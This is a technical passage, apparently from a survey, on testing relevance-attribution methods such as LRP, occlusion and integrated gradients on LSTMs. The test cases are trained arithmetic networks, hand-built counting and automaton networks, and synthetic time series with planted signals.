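If the two numbers are 0.8 and 0.5, the difference is 0.3, and the relevances should be +0.8 and −0.5. This answer is hard to dispute for a linear function and a baseline of zero. Occlusion replaces the 0.8 with zero, which lowers the output by 0.8 whatever the other number is. Gradient×Input multiplies the input by the slope of 1 and also gives 0.8. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give the same relevances. According to *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), LRP does too in a purely linear network.

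If the baseline for an absent number is instead 0.75, the middle of the range, the relevances become +0.05 and +0.25. They still add up to 0.3, but the second is now positive because subtracting 0.5 gives a larger result than subtracting 0.75.

With a nonlinear function, the methods no longer agree even with a zero baseline. If the task were to multiply the two numbers, the output would be 0.4. Occlusion and Gradient×Input would each assign 0.4 to both numbers, a total of 0.8, while the Shapley value would assign 0.2 to both. Neither answer is obviously the ground truth.

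The LSTM is nonlinear and only has to imitate a linear function on sequences like its training data, which always contain two relevant numbers. This makes the test easier for some methods than for others. A network with small errors over the whole range must have slopes close to 1 and −1, at least on average, so Gradient×Input is almost certain to give the right answer. Occlusion depends on how the network behaves when a number is missing, which training did not constrain.

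### Four ways to divide a product

Arras and colleagues compared four LRP rules for the product of a gate and a signal, such as the input gate times the candidate. In the table, a gate $z_g = 0.9$ multiplies a signal $z_s = -0.5$, and the product has relevance $R = -0.45$, the relevance it would have as the network's output.

| Rule | Formula for the gate | Formula for the signal | Gate (0.9) | Signal (−0.5) |
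|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | $0$ | $R$ | 0 | −0.450 |
| Proportional | $\frac{z_g}{z_g+z_s}R$ | $\frac{z_s}{z_g+z_s}R$ | −1.013 | +0.563 |
| Absolute | $\frac{\lvert z_g\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}R$ | $\frac{\lvert z_s\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}R$ | −0.289 | −0.161 |
| Half each | $\frac{1}{2}R$ | $\frac{1}{2}R$ | −0.225 | −0.225 |

All four rules preserve the total of −0.45. The proportional rule treats the product of gate and signal as if it were their sum. In the example, this gives the signal a positive relevance, even though only the signal makes the output negative. If the signal were −0.89, the denominator would be 0.01, and the rule would assign about −72 to the gate and +71 to the signal.

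Using absolute values prevents such explosions. But a gate close to 1 still receives more than half the relevance whenever the signal is smaller, even though the gate only lets the signal through.

The half rule follows from Gradient×Input. The derivative of $z_g z_s$ with respect to the gate is $z_s$, and multiplying it by the gate gives the whole product. The same calculation for the signal also gives the whole product, so the two shares add up to twice the product, as Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues showed in *MambaLRP* (2024). Halving both shares makes their sum equal the product.

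If one instead treats the gate as a constant, only the signal has a derivative, so it receives the whole product. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that this is the same as the signal-takes-all rule, which first appeared in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017). The rule is based on the idea that a gate controls the flow of information but isn't information itself.

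In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the rule. They approximate the product by a first-order expansion around the nearest point where it is zero. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so at that point the signal is zero and the gate has its original value. The gate's term in the expansion is therefore zero. The argument is exact only if the signal does not pass through a tanh. In the example, the signal's term is 0.9 × (−0.549) = −0.494, where −0.549 is the value before the tanh, while the true product is −0.45.

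### Addition is easy and subtraction is not

Arras and colleagues measured the correlation between each relevant number and the relevance assigned to it. A correct method should score 100% for both numbers in addition, and 100% for the first and −100% for the second in subtraction. They also measured the share of total absolute relevance assigned to the two relevant steps. The figures are percentages averaged over 50 networks.

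| Method | Addition: first number | Second number | Share on the two steps | Subtraction: first number | Second number | Share on the two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
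| LRP, half each | 29.0 | 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |
| LRP, absolute | 7.0 | 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |

Four methods succeed on addition, but only Gradient×Input and the signal-takes-all rule also succeed on subtraction. If a method spread its relevance evenly over 13 or 14 steps, about 15% would fall on the two relevant steps. The proportional and absolute rules do no better than this on subtraction, and occlusion isn't much better at 25.4%.

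A correlation can be perfect even if every relevance is half the size it should be, so Arras and colleagues also compared the sum of the two relevances with the output. On subtraction, the mean squared gap was 0.0006 for Gradient×Input and 0.0008 for the signal-takes-all rule. For occlusion and contextual decomposition it was about 0.05, which is worse than the 0.042 that would result from always assigning zero to both numbers.

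Results differ widely between networks, which the averages don't show. For contextual decomposition, the correlation with the first number has a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across the 50 networks. All of them subtract almost perfectly, so the method's success evidently depends on which solution each network learned.

Arras and colleagues attribute the contrast between the tasks to the order of the numbers, which matters only in subtraction. The range of the numbers could also contribute. Running the addition task with only positive numbers would help separate the two causes.

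### Blank steps and saturated gates

For occlusion, Arras and colleagues suggest that the network probably "gets confused" when one of the two numbers it has always received is missing, but they did not test this. It also can't explain the whole result, because about three quarters of the relevance falls on irrelevant steps, and blanking one of those changes the output even though both relevant numbers are still there.

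The blank itself is a more likely cause of this part. Every step in the training data has one non-zero entry, so the network was never trained on a step with two zeros. Zero is also well outside the range of the numbers in the subtraction task, whereas in the addition task it lies between the positive and negative numbers, which may be why the blanks do so little harm there.

The missing number may still explain why the second correlation is only −69%. If blanking the second number makes the output a constant $c$, whatever the first number is, occlusion gives the second number a relevance of $n_a - n_b - c$. Because both numbers vary equally, this relevance has a correlation of −71% with $n_b$, close to the observed figure. With 0.8, 0.5 and $c = 0$, the relevance of the 0.5 would be +0.3 instead of −0.5. This is only one possible explanation, because a mixture of quite different networks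 could produce the same average.

If that is what happens, occlusion correctly measures the network's response to a blank, and the mistake is expecting the network to follow the subtraction rule when there is only one number. One could test this by adding blank steps and missing numbers to the training data, with targets that follow the rule, and seeing whether occlusion then performs better.

Arras and colleagues suspect that saturated gates cause contextual decomposition's poor results, but again they did not test this. The method splits each gate's value into contributions from its inputs, which works poorly where the gate's curve is flat. The same problem occurs with tanh. If two inputs to tanh contribute 0.1 each, the output is 0.197, and the method assigns 0.099 to each. Removing either one lowers the output by 0.098, almost the same amount. If they contribute 3 each, the output is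 1.000 and the method assigns 0.5 to each, but removing either one lowers the output by only 0.005. One could test the suspicion by measuring how saturated the gates are in each of the 50 networks and checking whether the method does worst on the most saturated ones.

The way the method handles interactions could also be responsible. Murdoch and colleagues credit a word or number only with what derives from it alone. In subtraction, the second number gets its minus sign because another number arrived earlier. That is an interaction between the two, so the method may not credit the minus sign to the second number. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) presents a generalised version in which the experimenter chooses which interactions to count towards an input. The paper applies it to a language model with two layers of 650 units, but the tiny subtraction networks would be a good test because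 the right answer is known.

### Must a good method pass?

Arras and colleagues describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method in a more complex setting. It is clearly not sufficient, as Gradient×Input passes largely because the task is linear and does much worse than the signal-takes-all rule in their sentiment test. LRP also fails on a counting LSTM whose weights Hao set by hand, where it assigns zero relevance to some inputs that matter.

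It is harder to accept that a good method must pass this test. Occlusion and contextual decomposition both fail on subtraction, but in the sentiment test they are about as good as the signal-takes-all rule at finding the words that support a classification. The sentiment test works by removing words, which gives occlusion an advantage but not contextual decomposition. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues make the weaker claim that a method which fails on such a small network is "generally a less suited method". Even this claim depends on why the method failed. If occlusion failed because it replaces inputs with blank steps, it may work well with a more realistic replacement.

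### Larger networks can put the number in the gate

The success of the signal-takes-all rule may not carry over to networks of a realistic size. Arras and colleagues report, without giving figures, that its results on the arithmetic tasks get worse when the LSTM has more memory cells. They suggest that the gates of these larger LSTMs may also store the numbers. They add that this can also happen on the addition task if all the numbers are positive.

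A small example shows why this would make the rule fail. Suppose the candidate is always 0.9 because of its bias, and the input gate is $\sigma(x)$. For an input of 0.8, the gate is 0.690 and the cell receives 0.621. The rule passes all of the relevance to the candidate, where the bias absorbs it. The input gets no relevance, although only the input can change what the cell receives.

The short sequences also limit the test. LRP multiplies relevance by the forget gate at each step back through the cell. If the gate is 0.9, only 28% remains after 12 steps. This is reasonable when the network has forgotten most of an early input. But a network that subtracts correctly has to keep the first number intact, so the arithmetic test can't show how well a method handles forgetting.

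Arras and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a gate clearly carries information. An agent moves left or right along a line and collects coins, which earn a reward only if it has already picked up a moneybag. The agent receives the reward at the end of the episode. The researchers trained an LSTM to predict the reward from the sequence of states and actions, then used LRP to find which events were responsible for it. This LSTM has no forget or output gates, and its input gate depends only on the outputs of other memory cells.

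The signal-takes-all rule assigns relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag, because it ignores gates. The network stores the fact that the agent has the moneybag and uses this fact to open the input gate of a cell that counts coins, so the moneybag affects the prediction only through that gate. The proportional and half rules both assign relevance to the moneybag and to the actions that led to it, although a little relevance gets trapped in the gate at the first step.

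This LSTM is an easier test for the proportional rule than the arithmetic test, because its candidate is always positive and so can't cancel the gate in the denominator. Arras and colleagues show heatmaps for two episodes and no error rates, so we know that the signal-takes-all rule can miss a decisive event, but not how often it does.

### Digit counts and newer recurrent models

*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) trains a GRU on a related task. The network receives a sequence of digits and a query naming two of them, and predicts whether the first occurs more often than the second, with more than 99% accuracy. An erasure method explains each answer by searching for the smallest set of digits that preserves it, and the search always ends with a single digit.

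If the question is whether there are more 3s than 7s in the sequence 3, 3, 7, a single 3 gives the same answer as the whole sequence. That 3 is a sufficient explanation, but it doesn't show that the network has to compare two counts. Subtraction avoids this problem because its output is a number, and deleting the 0.5 from 0.8 − 0.5 should change the result.

The choice between gate rules has come up again with Mamba, a recent recurrent model. Its state $h_t$ and output $y_t$ follow the equations

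$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

where $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input and do much the same job as an LSTM's forget, input and output gates. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat all three as constants when they pass relevance back, which is the same idea as signal takes all. Mamba then multiplies the result by a further gate, and for this product they use the half rule.

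They evaluate these choices by deleting inputs in order of relevance. The score is the area under the output's curve when the least relevant inputs are deleted first, minus the area when the most relevant are deleted first, so higher is better. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the full method scores 4.715. The score falls to 0.144 if $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ are not held constant, and to 3.592 if the signal receives all the relevance at the further gate. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the same change to the gate lowers the score from 1.978 to 1.577.

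The half rule therefore does better at Mamba's additional gate, although it failed on both arithmetic tasks with an LSTM. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues argue that the rule stays closer to the gradient's direction. The kind of gate may also matter, because an LSTM's gate is always between 0 and 1, while Mamba's can be larger than 1 or slightly negative and so can more easily carry a number of its own.

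Gradient×Input is an even clearer example of a method that passes the subtraction test but performs poorly elsewhere. On ImageNet it scores −0.018, about the same as a random ranking (−0.001). In Mamba, each product of two input-dependent quantities can double the relevance, and these errors build up over many layers.

Researchers have also applied both rules to transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* discusses using the signal-takes-all rule for attention, with the attention weight as the gate. *RelP* (2025) applies the half rule to the gates in the Qwen2 and Gemma2 families of language models.

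For Mamba and similar models that process video, *READ* (2026) writes out the recurrence and traces the final state back to the inputs in a single forward pass. It reports results competitive with methods that need much more computation. Like the deletion scores for Mamba, this comparison uses real data, where the correct relevances are unknown. Training a small Mamba to subtract two numbers would take little compute and let researchers compare the gate rules against a known answer.

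## LSTMs with weights set by hand

The LSTMs that Arras and colleagues trained to do subtraction had evidently learned different solutions, and nobody knew what those were. Hao removed this uncertainty by setting every weight by hand.

A trained network can depart from the intended rule even when its predictions are accurate. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on pictures in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both meant to determine the label. The classifier reached 100% accuracy but relied only on the objects at the edge, so a faithful heatmap would have left the centre blank.

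### Three tasks and four networks

Hao took the tasks from formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In the counting task, the network reads a string of *a*'s and *b*'s and determines whether it has more *a*'s than *b*'s. In the letter-pair task, the string may also contain *c* and *d*, and the answer is true if the two letters of at least one of the pairs *ab*, *bc*, *cd* or *dc* appear in that order, adjacent or not. In the bracket task, the network reads the start of a string of round and square brackets and predicts the next closing bracket. After "([" the answer is "]", and after "([]" it is ")".

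The network for the counting task has a single unit, whose cell is the counter. The letter-pair task has two networks. One has seven counters. Four count the letters seen so far, and three count the *b*'s, *c*'s and *d*'s that complete a pair with an earlier letter. After "aacb" it has counted two *a*'s, one *b*, one *c* and one completed pair.

The other letter-pair network simulates a finite automaton, a machine that is in one of a fixed number of states and changes state according to the letter it reads. The network's forget gate clears the cell at every step. The candidate then marks the letter just read, and the input gate, which depends on the previous state, lets through only the entry for the correct new state.

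The fourth network solves the bracket task with a stack, a list of the brackets still open with the newest on top, and the top bracket determines the answer.

All four networks solve their tasks perfectly. Hao applied five attribution methods to them: the plain gradient, Gradient×Input, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP.

### Counting through "aaabb"

The counting network receives (1, 0) for an *a* and (0, 1) for a *b*. Its gates all have the value $\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is a large constant, so they stay very close to 1. The candidate is

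$$g_t = \tanh\big(u\,(x_{t,a} - x_{t,b})\big)$$

With Hao's setting of $u = 0.5$, each *a* adds tanh(0.5) = 0.462 to the cell and each *b* subtracts the same amount.

| Letter read | a | a | a | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell state afterwards | 0.462 | 0.924 | 1.386 | 0.924 | 0.462 |

The final hidden state is tanh(0.462) = 0.432, which is the score for "more *a*'s". The competing answer always has a score of zero, so the network outputs true.

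The order of the letters makes no difference, and every letter moves the counter by the same amount, so one would expect each *a* to get the same positive relevance and each *b* the negative of that value. The following scores come from working through the network's equations, with the gates at exactly 1 and a baseline of zeros.

| Method | Each *a* | Each *b* | Sum over "aaabb" |
|---|---|---|---|
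| Gradient, squared | 0.205 | 0.205 | 1.023 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.320 | −0.320 | 0.320 |
| Occlusion | 0.432 | −0.296 | 0.703 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.432 | −0.432 | 0.432 |
| LRP | 0.432 | −0.432 | 0.432 |

The squared gradient doesn't distinguish the letters, since they differ only in sign. Occlusion gets the signs right but gives an *a* more relevance than a *b*. Tanh flattens out as the count grows, so its output changes more when blanking an *a* lowers the count from 1 to 0 than when blanking a *b* raises it from 1 to 2.

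Gradient×Input scores follow the expected pattern but don't add up to the output, and the gap widens on longer strings. For a string of ten *a*'s, Gradient×Input gives each letter 0.00015, occlusion gives each 0.0003, and integrated gradients gives each 0.1. The output is so close to its maximum that changing any single *a* has little effect, and only integrated gradients divides the full score among the letters. A heatmap with colours scaled to the largest value would hide this difference.

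LRP is as good as integrated gradients on "aaabb", but not on every string. Across all the tasks, only Gradient×Input and integrated gradients on the counting task fully met Hao's expectations.

### How a balanced prefix goes blank

LRP has trouble when the string begins with an equal number of *a*'s and *b*'s. In "aba", the counter returns to zero after the second letter. LRP therefore gives the previous cell state no relevance at the third step, so the first two letters receive none.

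How often LRP returns blank scores for balanced prefixes depends on how saturated the gates are, that is, how close they are to 0 or 1. Hao varied the constant $m$ and found that LRP returned blank scores in 0.2% of cases at $m = 4$ and in 99.8% at $m = 12$.

The string "aba" shows why. At $m = 4$ the gates are 0.982, and this slight leak leaves the cell at −0.008 after "ab" instead of zero. At the third step, LRP passes −1.8% of the output's relevance back to this remainder. It then divides that amount between two terms, 0.446 from the *a* and −0.454 from the *b*, each about fifty times larger than their sum. The division magnifies the scores, and the first two letters end with 0.87 and −0.89 times the output. The correct values are 1 and −1.

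At $m = 12$ the gates are 0.999994 and the remainder is −0.000003. LRP's stabilising constant ε, which Hao set to 0.001, is now over three hundred times the remainder's magnitude, so the first two letters get scores of about 0.003 and −0.003, too small to see in a heatmap.

The blank scores are therefore mostly a side effect of the stabilising constant. Without it, and with unlimited numerical precision, LRP would give roughly 1 and −1 at either value of $m$. Zero is the correct total for "ab", since removing both letters leaves the count unchanged, but it is wrong for each letter separately because removing only one changes the count.

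Saturation does more damage when gates carry information. The slope of a gate is $\sigma(m)(1 - \sigma(m))$, which falls from 0.018 at $m = 4$ to 0.000006 at $m = 12$. Such a small slope is harmless in the counting network, because its gates never change, but not in the automaton network, where all stored information has to pass through a gate.

### Same answers, different heatmaps

The two letter-pair networks always assign the same class to a given string, but Hao found that their heatmaps look very different. For the automaton network, three of the five methods assigned relevance only to the last letter. In "aacb", that letter is the *b*, which matters only if an *a* comes before it.

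Because the automaton's forget gate clears the cell, earlier letters affect the next state only through the input gate. LRP with the signal-takes-all rule therefore assigns relevance only to the last letter. Gradients can pass through the input gate, but its slope is close to zero, and each further step back multiplies the gradient by another tiny slope.

This seems at first to conflict with Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom of *implementation invariance*, which requires networks with identical outputs to receive identical scores. Gradients and integrated gradients satisfy this axiom. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) explains that methods that propagate a signal other than the gradient backwards can violate it, because their scores depend on how the network is built.

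There is no conflict, because the axiom requires identical outputs for *all* inputs, including ones that aren't strings. Two networks can agree on every string, where each letter's entry is either 0 or 1, and still behave quite differently at values in between. The gradient depends on how the output changes when an entry moves from 1 to, say, 0.99, and integrated gradients passes through 0.5 on the way from the baseline.

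For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ can only be 0 or 1, then $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2^3$ always have the same value. When both inputs are 1, integrated gradients gives each a relevance of 0.5 for the first function, but 0.25 and 0.75 for the second. Gradient×Input gives 1 and 1 for the first and 1 and 3 for the second. The Shapley value and occlusion each give the same relevances for both functions, since they only set inputs to 0 or 1.

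The axiom holds but hardly ever applies in practice, because two training runs on text will almost never produce networks that agree on every vector halfway between two words. It is therefore of little use in deciding whether two equally accurate LSTMs should have similar heatmaps.

Occlusion also has a problem with the automaton if it replaces a letter with zeros. Without a letter as input, the candidate writes nothing to the cell, and the forget gate has already cleared the memory of the earlier letters. Blanking the *c* in "aacb" could therefore make the network forget both *a*'s and output false, which would give the *c* a high relevance although it belongs to no pair. Removing the *c* entirely would leave "aab" and would not change the output.

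### Removing letters until the answer changes

Hao also ran a letter-removal test on the two letter-pair networks. The test removes letters in order of relevance until the network's answer changes, so a better ranking requires fewer removals. With integrated gradients, the counter network's answer changed after an average of 47.5% of the string was removed, close to the best possible figure of 42.7%. The automaton network's answer changed after about 95% was removed, hardly less than the 96.1% for removal in random order.

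Even in the best order, many letters have to be removed, because a long string contains many pairs and a single one is enough for the answer to be true. Removing every *b* and *c* works, since the remaining *a*'s and *d*'s can't form any of the four pairs, and it leaves about half the letters in a random string. Random removal does badly because even a few remaining letters usually contain a pair. Five random letters contain one about 85% of the time.

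If letters are cut out rather than blanked, both networks give the same answer for every shortened string, so a deletion order that works well on the counter network must work equally well on the automaton. The counter network's heatmaps would therefore be much more useful than the automaton's own for finding the letters that the automaton's answer depends on. Cutting letters out also avoids the unnatural inputs that cause problems in deletion tests on real data, because every shortened string is still valid.

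### Which *a* gets the credit in "aacb"?

Knowing every weight doesn't determine a unique correct heatmap. In "aacb", either *a* is enough to form a pair with the *b*. On the counter network, occlusion gives both *a*'s a relevance of zero because removing one leaves the other, but Hao expected both to be highlighted. The table compares some possible answers, counting true as 1 and false as 0.

| Idea of relevance | a | a | c | b |
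|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does removing this letter alone change the answer? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Does the letter belong to any pair? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Is the letter in one smallest sufficient set? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is a correct answer to a slightly different question. Hao's expectation matches the third row, which is natural for someone who thinks of the task as finding pairs, but an attribution method isn't defective just because its definition matches a different row.

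Other work on evaluating explanations has faced the same difficulty. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) states which type of ground truth its test assumes, and warns that the test may penalise a method for ranking a redundant input above a strictly necessary one. According to *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023), researchers who take their ground truth from a transparent model have to define importance separately for each class of model. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) says that a classified input very probably has more than one sensible explanation, since every explanation simplifies the model.

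*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes that a method should not arbitrarily favour one of two redundant inputs. This rule counts against the last row of the table but doesn't help choose among the other three, which all treat the two *a*'s equally. The rule is also meant for inputs that are nearly copies of each other throughout the data, whereas the two *a*'s in "aacb" are interchangeable only because of the rest of the string.

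It's better to test on strings for which all four standards agree. In "acb" there is only one *a*, and without it the answer is false, so every standard would assign relevance to the *a* and the *b* and none to the *c*. A heatmap that highlights only the last letter is wrong by any of them. The worst failures on the automaton network therefore don't depend on what Hao expected, but occlusion's two zeros on the counter network do.

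### Trained gates are usually less extreme

Hand-set weights may be so unlike trained ones that a method's failures on them don't matter in practice. The evidence is mixed and differs between the counter and the automaton.

Training does produce counters. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained LSTMs with ten units to recognise strings of $n$ *a*'s followed by $n$ *b*'s, with $n$ up to 100. A dimension of the cell state clearly served as a counter, and the network was reliable up to $n = 256$. Beyond that it accepted strings with one *b* too many, because its gates were not fully saturated and the count drifted. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a counter that rises by 0.99 and falls by 0.98.

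If the gates alone cause that shortfall, their values correspond to an $m$ of about 3.9 to 4.6, the range in which LRP almost never went blank in Hao's test. The example is only an illustration, but it suggests that the 99.8% figure applies to counters far more exact than the ones training produces.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, give a reason why training doesn't reach such exactness. They built an LSTM with three hidden units by hand for the same language and compared it with the best one they could train. The hand-built network was correct for every $n$ up to 1,500, while the trained one, which had seen strings up to $n = 21$, first failed at $n = 73$. They then varied the hand-built network's weights and found that it was not at a minimum of the usual training objectives, even with the common penalties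 on large weights, so longer training would not lead to it. It became a minimum when they penalised the number of bits needed to write the weights down.

In networks trained on language, the gates vary a good deal. Li, He and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training*, recorded the gates of a German-to-English translation LSTM on 10,000 sentence pairs. Most values of the input and forget gates were around 0.5. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Karpathy and colleagues found several forget gates that were above 0.9 almost all the time. The cells behind those gates keep nearly everything, as the cells of a counter do. They found no forget gate that was almost always below 0.1, whereas the automaton network's forget gate is below 0.1 at every step. Some trained LSTMs therefore have cells that resemble the counter's, but the automaton,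 on which the methods did worst, looks much more artificial.

Saturation of the output is more common than saturation of the gates. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) reports that in LSTMs trained on the *a*'s-then-*b*'s language, the hidden state saturates sooner than counting requires. So the vanishing gradients in the example with ten *a*'s are a realistic problem.

A good reply to the objection is that the definitions of integrated gradients and LRP don't depend on how the weights were set, so a method offered for any LSTM has to work on these ones too. Zhang and colleagues formalize this by counting a method as faithful for a class of networks only if its faithfulness score stays above a threshold for every network in the class. A single failure is therefore enough to refute the claim that a method is faithful for the class.

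A single failure on a hand-built LSTM disproves the claim that a method works on every LSTM. But a hospital with one trained LSTM needs to know how often the method fails on networks like its own, and neither a failure nor a pass on a hand-built LSTM shows that. *Tracr* (2023), which introduced a tool for turning programs into transformer weights, recommends treating such evaluations as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique".

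### Hand-built networks after 2020

No one seems to have published another hand-built recurrent network for testing attribution methods. The closest successor is an image network by Zhang and colleagues, which identifies the most common colour among several coloured patches by counting the pixels of each colour. This is essentially the counting task with pixels instead of letters. They gave the network 17 layers and 675,033 weights to make it resemble an ordinary classifier.

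Integrated gradients and occlusion passed their test when the baseline was the images' background colour, a very dark grey with a value of 20 in each colour channel, but failed when it was pure black, a common default. Hao's counting network has an ideal baseline, because a step of zeros leaves the counter unchanged, and this probably helps explain why integrated gradients did so well on that network. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one.

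Most other work of this kind concerns transformers. Tracr compiles programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what a transformer can do. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists one collection of 121 such programs generated by GPT-4 and another of 86 programs with compiled transformers. Researchers use them mainly to test methods for finding the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, not to test heatmaps.

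*InterpBench* (2024) raises the question of realism for transformers too, arguing that Tracr's weights are too unrealistic for tuning interpretability methods. It instead trains transformers to implement a known computation, so that their weights and activations resemble those of ordinary trained networks. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), interchange intervention training can enforce a predetermined explanation in this way. The technique copies an internal value from one input's run into another's, and penalises the network unless its output changes as the intended program's would.

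This approach could give LSTMs with known counters and less extreme gates, which would show whether LRP's blanks and the automaton's last-letter heatmaps persist under realistic conditions. There is some evidence from transformers that the intended programs needn't be artificial. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from small trained transformers and found that the programs were often simple when the transformer generalised to longer inputs.

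Suitable recurrent networks already exist as well. Researchers have so far used the hand-built LSTM for *a*'s followed by *b*'s only to study training objectives. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) present small recurrent networks for addition and several formal languages in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, and prove that these networks give correct answers for every input. An evolutionary search found the networks, so nobody designed them to suit a particular idea of relevance. However, their units are not standard LSTM cells, so methods such as contextual decomposition would need new rules before anyone could test them on these networks.

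## Synthetic time series with a signal planted at known positions

Hao's networks read one letter at a time, but a hospital monitor or a brain scan produces dozens of values at every step. To test attribution methods on such data, experimenters generate noise, plant a signal at chosen steps in chosen channels, and train a network to detect it. A good heatmap should show high relevance where the signal is. With recurrent networks, signals near the start of a sequence are the hardest to highlight, because the gradient of the output with respect to an early input tends to fade.

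### How the gradient fades

By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to the input at step $t$ contains a product over all the later steps:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_T}\cdot\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\cdot\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, work this out for the LSTM and find that the forget gate largely determines how much of the gradient survives. This is easiest to see in the cell state. Each step multiplies the old cell by the forget gate, so if one ignores the indirect effects through the gates,

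$$\frac{\partial c_T}{\partial c_t} \approx \prod_{i=t+1}^{T} f_i$$

With a forget gate of 0.9, the product over 50 steps is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005. It is 0.605 with a gate of 0.99 and less than $10^{-15}$ with a gate of 0.5.

Ismail and colleagues' approximation makes the gradient fade much faster because it includes the output gate and the slope of tanh at every step. With an output gate of 0.5, their formula gives about $5 \times 10^{-18}$ instead of 0.005, even if the slope of tanh is at its maximum of 1. But the cell state passes from one step to the next without going through the output gate, so these factors should count only once, at the last step.

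A tiny gradient can be faithful. With a forget gate of 0.9, the memory of an early input and its gradient both shrink by a factor of 0.9 at each step, so a heatmap that shows almost no relevance for that input is correct.

A network can also retain information about an input while the gradient for that input vanishes. Take a simple recurrent unit $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$ whose inputs are all zero after the first. If the first input is 1, the state starts at 0.762, climbs to 0.957 and stays there. If the first input is −1, the state settles at −0.957. The output after 50 steps still shows the sign of the first input, yet its derivative with respect to that input is below $10^{-30}$, because tanh is nearly flat at these states and each step shrinks small changes. Occlusion avoids this problem because replacing the 1 with 0 keeps the state at zero, which gives the first input a relevance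 of 0.957.

### Forgotten or merely missed?

Ismail and colleagues tested the gradient as a measure of relevance on sequences of Gaussian noise with 100 steps and 100 channels. They added 1 to every value in a box of steps and channels for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The box covered the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30. They compared the absolute gradient with a reference map that was 1 inside the box and 0 outside. Their distance is the sum of the absolute differences divided by the number of values in the box, so a perfect map scores 0 and an all-zero map scores 1.

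| Network | Early box: accuracy | Distance | Middle box: accuracy | Distance | Late box: accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4% | 1.006 | 98.6% | 1.003 | 100% | 0.985 |
| LSTM with mean pooling | 99.9% | 1.024 | 100% | 0.974 | 99.9% | 0.997 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100% | 0.914 | 100% | 0.891 | 100% | 0.903 |

Accuracy helps show whether a heatmap misses the signal because the network failed to retain it or because the interpretability method is poor. On the early box, the plain LSTM barely beat guessing, so it evidently did not use the signal, and a correct heatmap would not highlight it. On the middle box, the LSTM was right 98.6% of the time, although the signal ended 30 steps before the output. The network had therefore used the signal, but the gradient method failed to highlight it.

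Fading can't be the only reason for the poor scores, though. Mean pooling averages the hidden states of all steps before the output layer, which gives every step a direct path to the output. The LSTM with mean pooling solved the early-box task almost perfectly, but its heatmap scored worse than a blank one. The distance measure may be partly responsible, because it depends on the size of the gradients as well as their position. A map with 0.001 on every value in the box and zero elsewhere would have the right pattern but a distance of 0.999.

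Ismail and colleagues' remedy, input-cell attention, feeds the LSTM cell a mixture of all the inputs so far at each step, with learned weights, instead of only the current input. The last step therefore has a direct connection to every input. This improved the distance for all three positions, but a score of around 0.9 is still closer to that of a blank map than to that of a perfect one. The method also requires training a new network, so it can't help explain an existing LSTM.

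The most convincing evidence that the gradient misses inputs comes from brain scans. Ismail and colleagues trained networks to recognise which task a person was doing from recordings of the task followed by a period of rest. A network trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so that period contained no usable information about the task. Yet when the LSTM's inputs were ranked by gradient, more than 70% of the top tenth came from the rest period.

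Deleting that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while deleting the inputs that the attention network ranked highest lowered it by 6%. The LSTM therefore depended on inputs that ranked low in its own heatmap, so simple forgetting can't explain their low ranking.

### Seventy datasets with a known signal

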